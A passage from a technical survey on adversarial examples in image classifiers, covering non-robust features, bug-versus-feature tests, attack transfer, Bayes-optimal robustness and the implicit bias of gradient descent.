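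Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large pictures, which made the higher-resolution versions more detailed. The three tasks were to identify 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and which of ten AI image generators had made a picture. For each task, they trained four network designs at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They trained each design at each resolution once in the ordinary way, once with adversarial training, once with JPEG compression and once with a denoiser, which made 192 networks in all.

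They first measured how localised the classes are. For each class, they found the smallest box that held all its images, with sides along the directions in which those images vary. The localisation rate is

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

A rate of 0.80 corresponds to a typical side of 0.45, and a rate of 2.91 to a side of 0.05. The table gives the average over the classes.

| Task | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
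|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI image generators | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

A class confined to such a box has a density U of at least exp(λn) somewhere. For this U, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if π times the mean squared change per value is greater than about λ. Even at the lowest rate, λ = 0.80, an attacker would have to change a typical value by about half the full brightness range before the bound became informative. The mean squared changes in real attacks are around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, so the bound gives no information about them.

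The rates are uncertain. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 values, and a box with non-zero volume needs more images than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had only 300 images of each kind of seed, so they made 100 altered copies of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. The resulting 30,000 or so images outnumber the dimensions by about ten to one at 32 × 32, but only barely at 96 × 96. With so few images per dimension, the narrowest directions appear narrower than they are, which may account for some of the rise. But the rates would have to be thousands of times smaller before the bound applied to real attacks. The boxes also don't show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

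The attacks did become easier by one measure. The next table gives the typical change per value, in brightness levels, that fooled the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

| Task | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AI image generators | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

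The total ℓ2 length of these changes rose from 2.9 to 4.6 for seeds, from 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.3 for the generators, because a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one. The larger images were therefore harder to attack when measured by total length, but easier when measured by change per value. If the change per value had stayed the same, the total length would have grown 6.25 times. If the total length had stayed the same, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' √n rule for vulnerability also predicts. The mean squared change fell between 6-fold and 22-fold. For some undefended networks, the total length fell too, as with a ResNet-50 that had to identify the generator (from 0.29 to 0.16).

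The classifier built on CLIP raises further doubt about the role of dimension. On seed images, the mean squared change fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 × 64 to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 × 400, while the total length of the change, calculated at each image's own resolution, rose from about 0.15 to 0.29. But CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224, so the network always received 150,528 values, and a larger input can't explain the fall. The cause may be fine detail, which an enlarged small picture lacks and which both the classifier and the attacker could use in a sharper one. This would also fit the large effect on the generator task, where the clues are faint traces in the image.

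Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the images or the networks. Their experiment cannot separate these causes because shrinking a photograph changes both its dimension and its detail.

### The cost of choosing the wrong class

A targeted attack has to reach one particular region, which may be a small part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. They assumed that every class region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, however many dimensions the cube has, and that the density of each class is bounded. Reaching a chosen class then requires an extra ℓ2 distance of at most about

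√(ln(1/V₀) / π)

This is 0.86 if every region fills at least a tenth of the cube and 1.48 if every region fills at least a thousandth. The extra distance does not grow with the number of pixels, so the extra change per pixel shrinks towards zero as images get larger.

In the experiments, targeted attacks on the most robust networks needed changes about 1.5 to 2 times as large as untargeted ones on average over the target classes, and about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large for the hardest target class. On seeds and food, the average ratio was lower at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64, as the theorem predicts. On the generator task, it first fell, then rose above its starting value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the ratio is unreliable there because the changes are so small.

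The agreement on seeds and food only weakly supports the theorem, because the theorem assumes a bounded density, which the localisation measurements contradict. Choosing which wrong class an attack produces may instead be easy because of how trained networks arrange their boundaries, with many wrong classes close to every image.

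## Do attacks exploit real patterns in the training data?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of a network's sensitivity to tiny changes comes from learning real patterns in the data, whereas the explanations so far mostly treat it as a defect. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class, even in photographs outside the training set. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change.

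### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

E stands for the average over images. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if some of the correlation survives the worst change δ that the budget allows:

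E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ = 0, so an attacker can, on average, turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

Suppose each image has two coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After scaling, both have a correlation of 0.71 with the label. If an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.2, the first correlation falls to 0.57 and the second to −0.71. The first coordinate is therefore a robust feature and the second is not, though both predict the class equally well in unaltered images.

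A classifier trained only for accuracy should use both coordinates. If they vary independently and follow normal distributions, the first alone gives 84% accuracy and the best combination gives 92%. But that combination weights the second coordinate ten times as heavily as the first, which reduces the distance between the boundary and the average image of a class from 1 to 0.2. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this model and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance, which treats all directions alike, and the data, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

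Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also relies on directions in which the data hardly vary. In their account, using those directions doesn't improve the classifier's accuracy on new images, whereas here it improves accuracy by eight percentage points.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels:

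1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to make the network output it. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or typically about two brightness levels per value.
3. They replaced the image's correct label with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on these images and labels, then tested it on ordinary test photographs with their correct labels.

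To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with the wrong labels. The target class was random in one version and always the next class on the list in the other, so that every cat became a "deer". Ilyas and colleagues also used a perturbation budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups animal photographs into nine broad classes. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

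| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The second network learned patterns from pictures of cats, and those patterns identify real deer. If the attack had exploited only quirks of the first network, what the second network learned would not have helped with real photographs.

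The version with fixed classes is the stronger test, even though its accuracy is lower. Gabriel Goh, a commentator on the paper, noticed that robust features can leak into the random version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by 0.1. Random labels reduce the feature's correlation with the label to 0, and the attack then raises it to 0.1. A network could learn from that weak correlation, even though the feature is robust. If every cat is instead labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would misclassify clean photographs, so leakage can't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

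*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offers another possible explanation, distillation, in which the second network simply copies the first through its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. It may be copying the first one's features, but this would produce an accurate classifier only if those features were useful.

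The same method works on medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, 2026) applied it to five collections of small images with a budget of 4/255. On tissue slides, a network trained only on the altered images reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over the classes, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, one trained the same way reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. They used random target classes, so some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features.

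Mouton and colleagues then measured what a network loses by relying less on fragile patterns. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on clean images and on images with artificial faults such as blur, noise and compression.

| Images | Ordinary, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarially trained, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
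| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The ordinary networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained ones on clean images in all five collections, but less accurate on corrupted images in all but the chest X-rays. This fits the idea that fragile patterns help only when images resemble the training data. But adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses. Training on corrupted images might also have narrowed the gap, but Mouton and colleagues did not try it.

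### Attacks and accuracy depend on the same directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr had reached a similar conclusion a year before Ilyas and colleagues, in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018). They collected the changes that DeepFool made to many images and found the main directions of those changes. When they kept only the components of the images along these directions, a fairly small number of directions was often enough to preserve most of a network's accuracy. DeepFool also needed the smallest changes when they confined it to the sets of directions that mattered most for classification.

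This must be true for a linear classifier, because the best attack follows the weights. For deep networks, the result is evidence against the idea that attacks work mainly through directions in which photographs hardly vary. If they did, a defender could remove those directions with almost no loss of accuracy.

Jetley and colleagues tried a defence of this kind on AlexNet by shrinking each photograph from 227 × 227 pixels to 100 × 100 and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Attacks made for the original network now changed 41.65% of predictions instead of all of them. When the same changes were made ten times as long, still only about 1.5% of the length of a typical image, they changed 88.30% of predictions. An attacker who accounts for the resizing can do better still by using the directions that remain.

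### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that fool one network without containing anything a new network can use. He trained ten further copies of the target network from different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

L(f, x′, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, true class)

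where f is the target network, the fᵢ are the copies and L is the loss. The first term pushes the image towards the target class on f, while the second keeps the copies' outputs correct. A pattern that all the networks associate with the target class would raise the second term, so the attack has to find something peculiar to f.

Both this attack and PGD almost always succeeded against f. Nakkiran then tested whether the altered images made a newly trained network give the same target class, and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed classes. The last column of the table shows the share of clean photographs that the network trained on the relabelled images assigned to the next class on the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content.

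| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools a new network | Relabelled training: correct class | Relabelled training: next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new network did not rely on the perturbations and learned to label cats as "deer". Even with ordinary PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, it relied more on the visible content than on the fragile patterns. Engstrom and colleagues report that with the original dataset the network relied more on the fragile patterns, so which one it relies on more seems to depend on how the attack is set up.

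Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was also robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. After it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could fool it.

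He also objected to the definitions. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that has the same value on every real image and differs only on other inputs, so every dataset with a useful feature has non-robust features in the formal sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow such constructions, but point out that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. An attack on such a feature would reverse only its meaningless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would then do badly on clean photographs.

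Engstrom and colleagues reply that repairing every bug would still leave a network fragile, because the useful patterns would remain. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples exploit these patterns.

### Telling bugs from features

If both kinds exist, which do ordinary attacks use? Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, divide adversarial examples into those that alter predictive patterns in the data and "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot of one trained network. To tell them apart, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average the copies' outputs. Their score for an attack is

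JSΔ = (distance between the average outputs for the original and altered image) / (typical distance for two clean images of the same two classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. When an attack causes a cat image to be classified as a dog, a score near 1 means the copies' outputs have changed about as much as they would between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means the outputs have barely changed, so the attack probably exploits a bug.

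Crawford and colleagues supported this reading by testing adversarial images with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts (augmentation) they had used in training. A network trained this way should learn patterns that survive such changes. When they augmented images altered by ordinary PGD at ε = 16/255, 95.1% kept their target label. For images made by Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept the target label, and 85.7% reverted to the label of the original image.

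They then scored successful attacks at different budgets. The table gives the share with a score below 0.10, which are the likely bugs. (Dashes mark budgets for which they give no figure.)

| ε in brightness levels | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
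| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

On the ordinary network, most attacks limited to one brightness level likely exploited bugs, but almost none did at the usual limit of eight levels. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting bugs takes smaller changes than exploiting useful patterns, and that PGD switches to useful patterns when larger changes are allowed.

Part of this shift may come from the score itself. Suppose all five networks respond to the same pattern but switch from "cat" to "dog" at slightly different strengths, between 0.5 and 0.7. An attack that stops at 0.55 might fool only the first network and look like a bug, while one that continues to 0.9 would fool all five. PGD keeps raising the loss after crossing the boundary, so it ends further past the boundary when the budget is larger. The share of apparent bugs would therefore fall as ε grew, even if every attack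 used the shared pattern.

Sharpness-aware training gives better evidence that the two kinds are distinct. This method looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. When attacks could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, it cut the share of likely bugs by more than half and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it didn't make the useful patterns harder to alter. The smallest change that altered them averaged 0.013 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about three brightness levels, with or without the method, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

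### Can a dataset make a network robust?

If fragile patterns in the data cause the problem, removing them should help. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them using an adversarially trained network, which should rely little on such patterns. For each training image x, they took another training image at random, changed it until the network's last activations before the logits nearly matched those for x, and gave the result x's label. Sabour and colleagues had used a similar search to imitate a guide image's activations, but they kept the changes small. Ilyas and colleagues set no limit, and their finished images looked like the class of x.

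Any pattern the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the random starting image, so it should carry no information about the new label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second dataset using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
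| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "robust" dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data gave the network some robustness, so the architecture and the training method cannot be the only causes of its fragility. But the network still lacked most of the robustness of the adversarially trained one.

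Some later tests found an even larger loss. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack to test networks trained on such datasets. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.93%, close to the original result. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and a dataset built from a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, it was only 3.52%. Crawford and colleagues found that robust accuracy at 8/255 was 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, but 2.0% for a network trained normally on the "robust" dataset.

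Li and colleagues inferred that robust features are not enough to make a classifier robust and that some of the weakness lies in the model. Bugs could explain that part, since ordinary training on a new dataset does nothing to prevent them. Crawford and colleagues tested this explanation and rejected it, finding that only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the new network were likely bugs at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

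The same doubt about attacks that go well past the boundary applies to that figure, but Crawford and colleagues also ran a test that did not use the score. They repeated the construction, this time matching the new network's activations. The resulting pictures looked like their random starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. The new network had evidently learned fragile patterns from the "robust" pictures. A robust network can build its features out of many fragile ones, so pictures that match its activations still contain patterns that another network can use in a fragile way.

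### Useful for what?

Li and colleagues also questioned whether non-robust features should count as useful, since even a meaningless mark added to every picture of one class would predict the label. They tested whether the features help with other kinds of learning by comparing ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture; masked-image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features and measured its accuracy on clean test images.

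Li and colleagues divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the "robust" dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it. Their definition requires only that a feature predict the label in real data, and the relabelling experiments show that these features do. A method trained without labels is unlikely to keep a faint pattern when the visible content explains far more of the image. A ratio of 0.307 also means accuracy is better than guessing if the method reaches more than about 33% on ordinary images.

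Fragile patterns can also mislead a network without any attack. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network classified 5,002 of them correctly, and only the adversarially trained network classified another 2,140 correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 to fine patterns that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of that group correctly.

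These patterns rarely work outside their own picture. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified photograph into another photograph, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. Small crops also changed which photographs were misclassified. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the group and added 873 new ones.

Some recovery is expected because the group was limited to photographs that the ordinary network misclassified, and changing them could only raise its accuracy. Many of the photographs may lie close to a decision boundary, which is consistent with the high turnover after a tiny crop and with the finding that networks of different designs had few of these photographs in common.

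### Why attacks transfer, and when they don't

The feature account gives a simple reason for transfer. If a fragile pattern belongs to the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn it, and a change that reverses it for one will reverse it for the others. This would explain why attacks transferred between Szegedy and colleagues' two networks, which had no training images in common. (Similar arrangements of features inside the networks, as in Stevinson and colleagues' toy models, could add to the effect.)

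Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then classified clean photographs most accurately were also the ones that the ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often after ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and a new network learns nothing useful from them. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture. This also fits if networks trained by different methods learn different fragile patterns.

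But networks that differ only in their random starting weights can respond very differently to an attack. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, trained ten copies of LeNet on the same MNIST digits and attacked one of them with several methods. For one handwritten 1, the altered versions made with the fast gradient sign method fooled none of the other nine networks. Those made with NewtonFool fooled each of the nine between 62% and 100% of the time. NewtonFool's changes were on average less than half as large, so size alone does not determine whether a change will fool other networks.

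Whether an attack transfers also depends on the image. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST digits, all very close to one network's boundary. They tried these on 100 other networks that differed from the first only in their starting weights. For examples made from the same digit, the transfer rate had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. Some digits presumably lie near the boundary in every network, so almost any attack on them transfers.

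Katzir and Elovici put typical transfer rates in earlier studies at 30% to 70%. They argue that an attacker who knows the target network's design and training data, but not its weights, still can't tell in advance whether a particular example will work. Shared features can explain why transfer rates are so high on average, but the outcome for a single image also depends on exactly where each network's boundary lies.

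## Why does ordinary training choose a fragile boundary?

A network may be fragile because using fragile patterns in the data makes it more accurate, or because training misses a robust boundary that is just as accurate. Telling which explanation is right requires knowing the best possible boundary, which nobody can calculate for real photographs. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) therefore made artificial images for which they could calculate it.

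### Comparing networks with the best possible classifier

If two classes are equally common and we know how likely each is to produce any given image, no classifier is more accurate than one that chooses the class more likely to produce it. Statisticians call this the Bayes-optimal classifier.

Richardson and Weiss split the CelebA face photographs by an attribute, such as smiling or not smiling, and fitted a statistical model to each group. Each model approximates a curved set of images with flat patches of few dimensions and adds a little noise in every direction off each patch. They drew new training and test images from the two models, and made 12 face tasks and three digit tasks this way. The images were slightly blurred but realistic. Networks trained on them were only about five percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs.

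Whether the best classifier is robust depends on the noise. If both classes have the same tiny amount of noise, and their patches are equally spread out, the best classifier picks the class with the nearest patch. Its boundary then runs halfway between patches of opposite classes. Richardson and Weiss proved that, however many pixels the images have, the distance from almost every image to this boundary is at least half the shortest distance between patches of opposite classes.

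The best classifier is fragile if one class hardly varies in some direction and the other varies a lot. Suppose two classes have the same average in one direction, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.5, and nothing else separates them. The narrow class is more likely only within 0.028 of the average, so the best classifier changes its answer when an image moves slightly further, although a person would see no difference.

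To create this asymmetry, Richardson and Weiss added one widely scattered group of images to each class. An average ℓ2 change of 0.9 was then enough to fool the best classifier of male and female faces, compared with 3.3 in the symmetric version. On these faces, changes below 1.5 were almost invisible and changes of around 3 were obvious.

They trained other classifiers on the symmetric versions, for which a robust and accurate boundary certainly exists. The table gives the average ℓ2 change that fooled each classifier.

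| Task | Best possible | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | Radial SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The networks were 98% to 100% accurate on all 15 tasks, but they were always more fragile than the best classifier. Making them wider or deeper, or training them on up to a million images, made no significant difference.

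The radial SVM scores an image by its distance from selected training images, and nearby ones count most. It was far more robust than the network, but less accurate on most of the face tasks (86% to 96%). On the eyeglasses, male/female and digit tasks, however, it was 100% accurate, so the training images for those tasks contained enough information to learn a boundary that was both accurate and fairly robust.

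However, the SVM's distances may be too high. The attack failed on 22% of the eyeglasses images even though it had no size limit, so the search must sometimes have got stuck.

### What gradient descent prefers

A large network can usually fit its training images in many ways. Gradient descent tends to find particular kinds of solution, even when the loss does not favor them over others. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias.

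Most of the theory concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After a network has classified every training image correctly, it can keep lowering a standard loss by enlarging its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction settles. For two-layer ReLU networks, earlier theorems show that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions (those for a point where no small adjustment helps) of the problem

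minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image xᵢ

Here θ is the list of all the weights, yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1) and N is the network's score. So among the values of θ that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side, training favours those with small weights.

In a linear classifier, small weights put the boundary far from the images for a given score, because the distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. In a network with a hidden layer, small weights do not guarantee that the score changes slowly as the pixels change. Training that favors small weights can therefore still produce a boundary close to the images.

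### An example with four clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that ordinary training chooses a fragile boundary when each class consists of several clusters whose centres lie nearly at right angles to each other. Min and Vidal (2024) describe a version simple enough to work through by hand in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*

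Take four perpendicular cluster centres of length 1, and let x₁ to x₄ be an image's coordinates along them. Clusters 1 and 2 form the positive class, and clusters 3 and 4 the negative class. Writing [t]₊ for t when it is positive and 0 otherwise, two possible scores are:

- averaging: [x₁ + x₂]₊ − [x₃ + x₄]₊
- separate: [x₁]₊² + [x₂]₊² − [x₃]₊² − [x₄]₊²

Both scores have the right sign at all four centres. An attack on the centre of cluster 1, (1, 0, 0, 0), can lower x₁ and x₂ by 0.25 and raise x₃ and x₄ by 0.25, giving (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The two sums in the averaging score are then equal, at 0.5 each, so this change, which has length 0.5, reaches that score's boundary. With the separate score, the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which is 0.71 away and halfway to a centre of the other class.

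With K clusters, the averaging classifier fails at a distance of 1/√K, while the separate classifier stays correct up to a distance of 0.71. For 100 clusters, the averaging classifier fails at a distance of only 0.1, which takes a change of just 0.01 in each coordinate because, as in the linear explanation, many small changes add up.

In the theorem of Frei and colleagues, images in d dimensions scatter around k cluster centres, each of length √d. A robust network needs only one hidden unit per cluster, with a threshold that keeps the unit inactive for the other clusters. This network withstands any change up to √d/8. Gradient flow instead leads to a network that classifies new images accurately, but a change of order √(d/k) can fool it, however many hidden units it has.

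One direction of change works for nearly every image, with its sign reversed for the other class. It also works for every network that gradient flow might converge to. The theorem therefore implies that universal perturbations exist and that attacks transfer between these networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already reached a similar result, but only for attacks on the training images.

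The proof requires very high dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, with exactly perpendicular cluster centres of length 55, its conditions allow nine clusters if the images lie about 1 from their centres, but not even one if they lie about 55 away.

### Why the hidden units learn averages

Min and Vidal trace the averaging to the start of training. If the initial weights are tiny, each hidden unit first changes direction and only later grows. Suppose a unit for the positive class points along (0.8, 0.6), between the centres of clusters 1 and 2. In a ReLU network, both clusters pull on it equally, so it turns towards their average. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a steeper function. In one version, this function weights each cluster's pull by the squared cosine of the angle between the unit and the cluster's centre. The pulls are then in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, so the unit turns towards cluster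 1.

In simulations with ten clusters, networks with the steeper function learned the separate centres and were much more robust. When trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, they also resisted attack better than ReLU networks and were slightly more accurate. But their units did not learn individual digits, so the cluster theory does not fully explain the gain.

Min and Vidal conjectured that ReLU networks end up with the averaging classifier. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for ordinary gradient descent with a fixed output layer, assuming that the dimension grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. They also proved that the network learns each centre separately, and becomes robust, if it is trained on cluster labels instead of class labels.

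To test this on photographs, they trained one ResNet-18 to tell five of the CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, and another to name all ten. They then merged the second network's outputs into the same two groups. The network trained with finer labels had higher robust accuracy. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) had found that networks with more classes were easier to fool, but its networks' outputs were not merged, so an attacker had more wrong classes to aim for. Finer labels are not enough, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with ten labels still have 0% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget.

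Even when gradient descent heads for the most robust boundary, it can approach it slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0. After t steps, the actual boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

where the w's and b's are the weights and thresholds of the two units. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. Halving the error therefore means squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

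Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to converge no faster. But slow convergence alone would not produce the tiny distances to the boundary found in image classifiers. If the constant is 1, the error after a thousand steps is roughly 1/ln(1,000), or 0.14, and the boundary is 86% as far from the nearer point as it could be.

### The boundary before training

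Training starts from random weights, and a random boundary already lies close to most images. If a linear score w · x has d independent random weights of typical size s, the score is typically about s‖x‖ and its gradient has length s√d, so the distance to the boundary is about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with values near 0.5, that distance is 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly.

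Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the distance is again of order ‖x‖/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, for deep networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the output is small and the gradient stays large throughout the area around the image, so following the gradient changes the sign of the output after only a small move.

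"Most" here means that, for any fixed image, nearly every random draw of the weights produces a network with an adversarial perturbation. This theorem holds for any data, even data that another network could classify robustly, whereas the theorems about high dimension cover every classifier but only on certain kinds of data.

In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) recounts that later work removed the condition on the layers and showed that one gradient step is enough. Daniely extended the existence result to convolutional networks, but without a way to find the perturbations. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) supplied one in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that, for a fixed image with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the network's answer with a probability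 of at least 0.95. If most of the values are not close to 0, the step has essentially the shortest possible length, which is of order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the total number of values.

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth alternative to ReLU. It also requires the number of input channels to grow with the logarithm of the number of pixels. Colour photographs have three channels at any resolution, so the theorem does not apply to sufficiently large ones.

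A more basic limitation is that an untrained network's answers are meaningless, so changing one does not create an error. Trained networks are also a tiny, unusual fraction of all possible networks, so a result about most networks could fail for every trained one. Daniely and Schacham also attacked some trained networks that classified MNIST digits as odd or even. They scaled the digits to length 28, for which the theory suggests a distance of about 1, and most digits needed changes of a few units to change the network's answer.

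Some networks stay close to their starting weights throughout training, which theorists call lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proved that such networks can generalise well and still fail after a single attack step. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) found that badly scaled starting weights can make lazy networks more fragile, which fits Melamed and colleagues' argument about leftover weights. But a network that starts out fragile doesn't have to stay that way, because adversarial training also starts from random weights and still moves the boundary away from the images.

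### Would more data help?

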